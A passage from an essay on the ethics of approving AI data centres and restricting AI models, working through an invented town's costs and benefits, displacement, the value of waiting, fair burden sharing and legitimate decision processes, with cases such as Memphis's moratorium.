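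Their other argument is that the data centres will be built somewhere else anyway. If this claim about displacement is true, even an impartial observer should accept it. With d at 0.9 and no income weights, the mayor can approve the project while counting the shopkeeper's dollar in full. She should use this argument only if she has some evidence for it, because with d at 0.5 she would again need the 45-cent discount.

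Winning an election does not entitle a mayor to impose risks on strangers that her residents may not impose themselves. Pogge (1992), in *Loopholes in moralities*, criticises moral codes that permit representatives to do what would be wrong for the people they represent. Such codes encourage people to hire representatives to get round moral protections. If 20,000 residents may not endanger strangers for $900 each, they cannot gain permission by electing someone to do it for them. The mayor's mandate does give her a duty to fight for whatever share of any gains she can fairly win for them.

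### Companies

A company's managers also have special obligations, because they have made promises to shareholders and customers. They may serve paying customers first, and Anthropic could reasonably give its early Mythos partners a head start. But shareholders can't authorise managers to endanger people, just as voters can't authorise officials to do so. *Two approaches to stakeholder identification* (2004) applies an idea much like Goodin's to business. It treats a company's responsibilities as practical rules derived from general moral considerations, so a group can have a claim on a company without an existing relationship. On this approach, the shopkeeper can have a claim without being a customer.

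Gary Salamido, who heads the North Carolina Chamber, a business group, told Carolina Journal that data centres "will be built somewhere". This is a weaker excuse for a developer than for a town, because much of the displacement a town faces is the same company building at its next site, which the company can control but the town can't. A developer can fairly count only what its rivals would build if it held back, so its displacement rate could be far below the town's 0.9.

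Anthropic's case for dropping its unconditional promise to pause is better on this point, because it concerns what less careful developers would do if Anthropic stopped alone. That argument is impartial, since it would hold even if Anthropic earned nothing from its models. But Anthropic does earn a great deal from them, and it estimates its rivals' behaviour itself, so outsiders have good reason to want somebody else to check.

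### National governments

A national government represents many more of the people at risk than a town does, but still only a small share. When d is 0.5, Americans bear about $1.7 million of the world's $40 million loss. To approve the project, a government that counted American losses in full would have to count each dollar of foreign losses at less than about 43 cents, which is close to the town's threshold of 45 cents.

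The usual national justification is the race with China. The White House wrote in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and promised economic and military benefits. The economic benefits don't justify favouring one's own country when other people bear the risk. Pogge (1996), in *The bounds of nationalism*, argues that the priority governments may give their own citizens is limited in scope, and making them richer by endangering foreigners is a clear case for a limit.

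The military part is much stronger. Under Goodin's theory, a state's central job is to protect its citizens from hostile powers, and most people accept that self-defence can put some bystanders at risk. But the people of Lagos are not threatening anyone, so the government would need to show that more computing would reduce the threat, that the danger to bystanders is proportionate, and that no safer method would work. A general statement about who will set standards does not show any of this.

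President Trump's claim that China would take any data centre Americans turn down also relies on displacement. But if China answered each new American site with an extra one of its own, refusing one site would prevent two, and d would be −1. The world's net loss from approval would then be $160 million a year, and officials could justify approval only by counting a foreigner's dollar as less than 11 cents. China's government could make Trump's argument about American sites, and each side would then be adding to the danger to protect its people from the other. A government worried mainly about its rival's progress should therefore prefer an agreement that slows both countries, if it can verify one, to a larger lead that its rival will try to close.

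## Choosing when someone must lose

Suppose the invented town pays its 3,000 nearest residents enough to cover their losses. Approval still exposes the rest of the world to as many as 12 expected deaths a year. Refusal costs each of the other 17,000 residents $1,059 a year, and no institution exists through which the rest of the world could compensate them. The council therefore has to choose which group will lose.

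It can work through seven steps:

1. Confirm that somebody really looked for terms that leave nobody worse off.
2. List who loses under each option, and how much.
3. Compare what the different methods recommend.
4. If they conflict, prefer the option that is easier to reverse, and use the time to learn.
5. Share the burden fairly and compensate the people who bear it.
6. Publish the reasons.
7. Set a date for a review, and name the events that would bring it forward.

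### Finding out who loses

A developer saves money if the council believes that quieter equipment is impossible, so the council should ask what the equipment would cost and pay an independent engineer to check the answer. In the invented town, a real search for alternatives would have meant pricing the quieter cooling, the yearly payments and the checks on who rents the computers, not just comparing the developer's first plan with refusal.

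The list of losers has to include those who lose if a project is refused as well as those who lose if it is approved, on both sides of the town boundary. Lochbuie, a small town in Colorado, adopted a five-year moratorium on AI data centres because residents feared for their water. Its mayor writes in *My town passed a data center moratorium. Yours can, too* (Jeffery, 2026) that neighbouring Brighton then announced a proposal for one. "We'll see the lights and hear the noise," a Lochbuie resident said. The developer withdrew after people in Brighton objected too, and Brighton's council moved towards a one-year pause of its own. Jeffery doesn't say that the developer had ever wanted to build in Lochbuie, so the moratorium may not have displaced the project. But the case shows that a town can refuse data centres and still face a proposal for one just across its boundary, with no vote on it and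 no share of the tax.

### When the methods disagree

| Method applied to the invented town | Displacement rate (d) = 0 | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| UK upper limit on mass deaths, scaled up | Refuse | Refuse |
| Cost-benefit total, unweighted | Refuse (−$62m) | Approve (+$10m) |
| Cost-benefit total, poorer residents' costs counted double | Refuse (−$74m) | Refuse (−$2m) |
| Outsiders' deaths counted in full, their services ignored | Refuse (−$102m) | Approve (+$6m) |
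| Strongest individual objection, neighbours unpaid | Refuse | Refuse |
| Strongest individual objection, neighbours paid | Approve | Approve |

It is more useful to ask what each disagreement depends on than to count the verdicts, which would be a mistake because several of the methods use the same estimates and would all be wrong if those estimates were. The answers from the second and fourth methods change with d, a fact that somebody could investigate. The second and third methods disagree at d = 0.9 because they give different weight to a poorer person's dollar, and no investigation will settle that.

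When a missing fact causes the conflict, the council should prefer the option that is easier to undo. A data centre may run for 20 years or more, while the council can reconsider a refusal when the next application arrives. For the same reason, a developer that is unsure about a model should try closed access before publishing the weights, which it cannot take back. But the effects of refusal and delay can also be hard or impossible to undo. A town that refuses may lose its grid connection to another customer, and a patient may die during a delay.

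### What a year's wait is worth

Quasi-option value is economists' term for the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until more is known. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits and finds that the forest contains valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320. If it finds none, preserving the forest is worth 60 and clearing it is worth 140. Waiting lets the government choose between preserving and clearing once it knows what the forest contains, whereas clearing immediately rules out the 320.

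Suppose the town's council thinks that d is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0 and that a year's study would reveal which. If approval is irrevocable, it is equally likely to gain $10 million a year or lose $62 million a year, an expected loss of $26 million a year.

| Total over ten years, no discounting | If d = 0.9 | If d = 0 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve now, irrevocably | +$100m | −$620m | −$260m |
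| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait a year, then approve only if the total is positive | +$90m | 0 | **+$45m** |

The quasi-option value is $45 million, the difference between waiting and the better of the two immediate choices. This is also the most the study could be worth. Waiting remains the best choice even if the council is fairly confident that the project is good, because a mistake would cost much more than a year's delay. Approving immediately would be better only if the council were more than 98% sure that d was 0.9.

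These figures depend on the study giving the right answer. If it were right only 80% of the time, a finding that d was 0.9 would leave a one-in-five chance of losing $62 million a year. Approval after that finding would lose an expected $4.4 million a year, so the council would refuse whatever the study found, and the study would be worth nothing. At 90% accuracy, it would be worth $12.6 million.

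A year may well be too short to learn d, because somebody would have to follow refused projects until the computing appeared somewhere else, and data centres take years to build. Towns that pause are usually studying something different. Greenwood reports that Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August 2026 to write local rules. In November its council debated them for more than three hours and sent part of the package back to the planning commission. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 2027 to assess regulations and land use. A town can use that work to decide how much noise to allow, but not to find out whether its refusal makes anyone abroad safer. The OECD points out that there is nothing to gain from delay if it cannot reduce the uncertainty.

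There is also little evidence on how much waiting is worth in practice. The OECD cites a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits. A council should therefore probably pay to measure its wells before it spends money on anything else.

Developers must also decide when to pause. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that can stop for a fixed period of safety research, either now or after building stronger models. Pausing early protects every later model, but some of the findings may go out of date. Stronger models could make the research more productive, but the developer faces their risks without that protection in the meantime, and the pause itself may be more dangerous once those models exist. If the research is equally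 productive at any time and never goes out of date, pausing first is best, so a developer that plans to pause later needs evidence that waiting is better.

### What waiting costs

If d is 0.9, waiting a year costs the invented town $18 million, but costs everyone together only $10 million. The town bears the cost of a study that mostly protects other people, so a national government has good reason to pay for the study and perhaps for some of the delay.

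Waiting is expected to turn out $305 million better than immediate approval. An urgent benefit could reverse this, but the town would need one that is available only in the first year and worth at least that much, or about 30 lives at $10 million each. Such a benefit is hard to think of, since a data centre would take longer than a year to build.

In a Korean study of a warning system for cardiac arrest, deaths among sepsis patients were 22% lower after adjustment. If that effect is real, about 22 more patients would die if a hospital with 1,000 sepsis admissions a year and the same initial death rate waited a year to deploy the system. Such a narrow system poses only a tiny risk to outsiders, so almost the only reason to wait is doubt about whether it works.

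A hospital could also wait forever, because next year's system will always be better. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how organisations adopt AI, shows that faster progress can make adoption more attractive in the long run but less attractive today. This happens mainly when the hospital cannot easily swap a new model into the system it has installed. A large immediate benefit favours adopting the system widely now, because the hospital would miss that benefit by waiting or running only a small pilot. A trial on a few wards is often a sensible compromise, but the board should decide in advance what result would lead it to extend the system to the other wards.

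The harm from restricting a model depends on who has to wait for it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated attackers, who may steal a model or use a foreign substitute, with ordinary defenders, who often can't. Its baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get something equivalent and defenders take about 1.43. Under these assumptions, 61% of the attackers would have an equivalent after a year of restriction, compared with only 50% of the defenders, so a hospital could be waiting for a tool that its attackers already use.

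Release may still be wrong, because casual criminals have few other ways to get such a model and release would give them nearly its full power. Commey finds that each of the four policies he compares, from tight control to open weights with few restrictions, is best under some assumptions.

Giving selected defenders early access helps only if they finish their repairs before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders take six months on average, with some much faster than others, and the developer releases the model to everyone after six months. With Commey's figure for attackers, a given defender has about a 52% chance of finishing in time. A developer could fairly end the restriction when enough defenders have finished their repairs, instead of on a fixed date.

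### Sharing the burden

Sometimes a community has to bear harm for a wider benefit, as when a state needs a power line or a computing site and overrides a town's refusal to host it. The state should then consider the harm the community already bears, because residents breathe the total pollution, even though new generators may add only a little.

The phrase "sacrifice zone", which a Holyoke councillor used about her own city, describes something worse than an unequal share. One polluting site makes nearby land cheaper, which attracts the next site, so existing damage becomes a reason to add more. In 2020 a representative of a company planning an oil pipeline through Boxtown, the Memphis neighbourhood near xAI's turbines, called the route "a point of least resistance". The company later dropped the project.

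Grouping noisy facilities in one district may disturb fewer people than spreading them across ten. If that is the reason for grouping them, the state should offer to buy the homes in that district at what they were worth before the first facility arrived. Schön and colleagues want governments to weigh social benefits against environmental and justice costs before any major expansion of AI infrastructure. This would at least record accumulated burdens, but it wouldn't protect a neighbourhood that loses every weighing, so the state also needs to cap the total burden in any one place.

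When several places are equally suitable, a lottery can choose between them. The philosopher John Broome argued in *Fairness* (1990) that if people have equal claims to something that cannot be divided, an equal chance of getting it partly satisfies each claim. The same reasoning applies to avoiding a burden. Suppose the invented town had three equally good sites, each with 3,000 people nearby who would bear costs of $4,000 a year if their site were chosen. Before the draw, each person would expect to gain $167 a year, because their $1,500 share of the tax revenue is more than their expected cost of $1,333. After the draw, the 3,000 people near the chosen site would each lose $2,500 a year. The lottery makes the choice of site fair, but the town should still compensate those people.

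A region can rotate burdens by putting each new unwanted facility in a different community, since moving a data centre every few years is impractical. But later hosts may back out. In the 1980s, several south-eastern American states agreed to take turns hosting a site for low-level radioactive waste. South Carolina already had one, and North Carolina was to build the next. North Carolina received about $80 million towards the site but never built it, and left the agreement in 1999. A community that goes first should therefore get something it can keep, such as money held in trust, in case the others refuse their turn.

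People who bear a loss for the public are owed compensation whether or not they consent. American governments must pay for land they take from an unwilling owner, but a neighbour who loses only peace and quiet usually gets nothing. That is hard to defend, because the neighbour has also given something up for the public. Paying compensation does not give anyone the right to break health limits.

### Options that nobody can rank

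Better information will not always settle a choice. The philosopher Ruth Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) describes someone choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie by taste alone. They try both and find neither tastier. If the two were exactly equal, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it the better choice. But the pie with cream may still seem neither better nor worse than the sorbet, in which case the original pie and the sorbet were not equal. The person already knows how both taste to them, so they aren't missing any information.

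A council can try the same test. Suppose approving and refusing a project seem equally good, and the developer then offers the library another $500,000 a year. If the extra money decides the question, the options were close to equal. If it makes no difference, they probably differ in kind. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Joseph Raz thought such options cannot be compared at all, and other philosophers think "better" is too vague to apply.

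Chang thinks it would be irrational to decide such a case by tossing a coin. A person can instead commit to one of the options, which gives them a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to philosophy rather than law can make philosophy the right career for them.

Settling a choice by commitment works better for a career than for a council vote. Someone who commits to philosophy accepts the low salary for themselves, but a council that commits to growth imposes the risk on other people, such as a shopkeeper in Lagos. The council's commitment can still be worth something if it binds later decisions. A town that refuses a data centre to protect people abroad should also refuse the next one, even if the tax offer is larger or the developer is a friend of the mayor.

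Councils should also be slow to conclude that options are on a par. Chang accepts that we need more confidence when more is at stake. For example, we need to be surer that we didn't leave a baby in a hot car than that we didn't leave the kitchen lights on. In the invented town, the methods disagree mostly because d is unknown, and calling the options unrankable would give the council an excuse not to find it out.

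### What a justified choice leaves behind

Bernard Williams argued in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) that when two duties conflict, choosing the more important one does not cancel the other. The unmet duty leaves what philosophers now call a moral remainder. In *Moral Luck* (1976) he gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. We would think badly of the driver if he felt only the regret that a bystander feels. The driver will want to do something for the family.

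Some philosophers reply that if an act was right overall, the person who did it has nothing to make up for. Regret could also do harm by making officials avoid decisions that somebody has to make. Williams thought regret was useful in politics because officials who are reluctant to do something harmful when it is necessary are more likely to refuse when it isn't.

For the invented town, the remainder is mostly practical. If the council approves, it still owes the nearest residents an explanation, their payment and priority for any money spent on reducing noise. It can do little for the shopkeeper directly, but it can support disease monitoring and press for a national rule on checking customers. If it refuses, it owes something to residents who needed the tax revenue, such as families whose school will now close.

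*Tragic Choices* (1978), by Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, describes how societies avoid admitting that they are choosing who must lose. It separates the decision about how much of a scarce good to provide from the decision about who gets it. In the early 1960s a committee in Seattle chose which patients would receive kidney dialysis, partly by judging their worth to the community, and the public was appalled. In 1972 Congress agreed to pay for nearly everyone who needed it. That ended the visible choice between patients, although money spent on dialysis could no longer go to people dying of other things. Calabresi and Bobbitt thought societies tend to move from one method to another as the drawbacks of each become obvious.

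American data-centre policy has a similar gap. Hundreds of councils decide who will live beside the buildings, while hardly anyone decides how much risk from AI the country should accept. Every council can truthfully say that its hearing is about land use. Making the larger choice openly has a drawback, because a legislature would have to state in public how many expected deaths it will tolerate, but people cannot challenge that figure if it is kept hidden.

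### Reasons the losers could accept

People who disagree about how to weigh lives against money may still agree on a fair way to decide. Daniels (2000), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, argued this about health systems that cannot afford every treatment. People disagreed about whether to give more priority to the worst off or to add up benefits, and general principles had proved too vague to settle real cases.

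Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions for a legitimate decision:

- **Publicity.** The decision-makers publish the grounds for their decision.
- **Relevance.** The decision rests on reasons that the people affected can agree are relevant.
- **Revision.** People can challenge the decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- **Enforcement.** Somebody makes sure that the other conditions are met.

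*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains that the reasons for a decision must satisfy "fair-minded" people, who want terms they can justify to one another. The losers need not like the decision, but they should be able to see why a reasonable person would make it. Daniels and Sabin report that their ideas influenced NICE, the body that advises England's health service on which treatments to fund.

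An 18-month moratorium on data centres failed in the Memphis council on a 6–6 tie. On 20 October 2026, the council passed a 135-day pause by 7–5. Anthropic made a comparable decision about a model when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

| Condition | Memphis's 135-day pause | Anthropic's restriction of Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Met: the city published a draft law with its reasons | Partly met: Anthropic explained the danger, but not clearly how it chose among applicants |
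| Relevance | Met for local effects: power, water, noise, traffic and air quality | Met for the restriction itself, less clearly for who got in first |
| Revision | Mostly met: the pause expires, and the council is still discussing permanent rules | Partly met: Anthropic widened access, but an excluded hospital could not appeal to anyone outside the company |
| Enforcement | Partly met: courts can review the pause, but local enforcement against xAI's turbines was weak | Not met: no outside body supervised the process |

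Memphis meets the conditions better, mainly because a city council already has to publish its laws and answer to courts. Anthropic may still have made the better decision, because the conditions test whether people have reason to accept a decision as legitimate, and a legitimate decision can be wrong.

Boise, Idaho, moved faster than Memphis. The mayor proposed a moratorium on 6 November, the council held a hearing and approved it four days later, and it took effect immediately. Opponents had little time to prepare. The city could reply that a long notice period invites developers to apply before the rules change. A short emergency pause followed by a full hearing would address both concerns.

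The relevance condition causes the most trouble. *The ethical canary*, a paper on setting priorities in healthcare, reports critics' complaints that it is too indeterminate and disregards some kinds of reasons, including religious ones. A tribe might object to building on sacred land, for example, and its members could fairly ask who decided that this was less relevant than traffic. Global risk raises a similar problem. Most people would agree that a chance of killing strangers is relevant, but the law may not let a council refuse a permit on that ground. If fear of AI decides the votes and the written record mentions only traffic, the council has not met the publicity condition. It would do better to refuse on local grounds only if those grounds are sufficient, and to raise its other concerns openly with the state or national government.

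The people who lose also need enough seats on the deciding panel to be heard. Daniels describes two hospital committees that decided on new technologies. The single lay member of the cardiac committee was less effective than the three on the cancer committee. One neighbour on a panel of engineers and developers would probably struggle to be heard too.

An AI developer can set out its reasons in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Ziosi and colleagues note that other industries have long used safety cases, but warn that they work better for mature technologies and may create false confidence when some dangers are still unidentified. Developers should therefore specify in a safety case what would prove it wrong.

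### Review and reversal

Those conditions can trigger a review. The invented town's council could agree to reopen the decision if an independent estimate put the added risk above 2.75 in a million or the tax revenue below $20 million a year, which are the break-even points when d is 0.9. It could also agree to do so if night-time noise at the nearest bedrooms broke the limit, or if tests showed that the checks on customers did not work. The council should also set a review date, perhaps two years after the first building opens, in case nobody notices that a condition has been met.

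The council should review a refusal too, and reconsider it if good evidence shows that refused projects end up in places with no checks, or if a national rule lowers the risk.

The power to reverse an approval has to be in its original terms. In many American states, a developer that has built in good faith under a valid permit gains a right to keep using that permit, so a council that changes its mind may have to compensate the developer. The council can avoid this by approving one building at a time and basing each new approval on the results of the last building. AI developers can take the same staged approach with models. Ziosi and colleagues describe guidance under which an AI developer reassesses the risk after adding safeguards and, if the risk is still unacceptable, adds more safeguards, halts deployment or recalls the model.

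### Signs of a bad process

Officials who choose the weights after seeing the result can get almost any answer they want. At d = 0.9, counting poorer residents' costs double is enough to change the decision on the invented project from approval to refusal. The council should vote on the weights before the analysts calculate the totals. Risk management standards likewise call for organisations to set their criteria at the planning stage.

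A subtler trick is to apply displacement to the risks but not to the benefits. A developer may argue that the danger will exist anyway because someone else will build, then claim the full value of the services as though nobody else would provide them. At d = 0.9, this turns a gain of $10 million into one of $46 million and lowers the break-even displacement rate from 0.775 to about 0.52. Opponents can do the reverse and count all the deaths but only a tenth of the services, which produces a loss of $98 million. Using different rates for risks and services is justified only with evidence that they are displaced to different degrees.

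Secret terms are another warning sign. Daniels wrote that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved." A developer may have good reason to withhold details of a software flaw or the layout of its security system, but it has no comparable reason to hide how much water it will use, what tax it will pay or what it has promised the people who agreed not to object.

Finally, some reviews cannot force any change. A committee may meet every year, publish its noise readings and recommend improvements that the company is free to ignore. Before the vote, residents should ask what the reviewers could order the company to do if they found it had broken the limit, and who would pay if they ordered it to switch the machines off.
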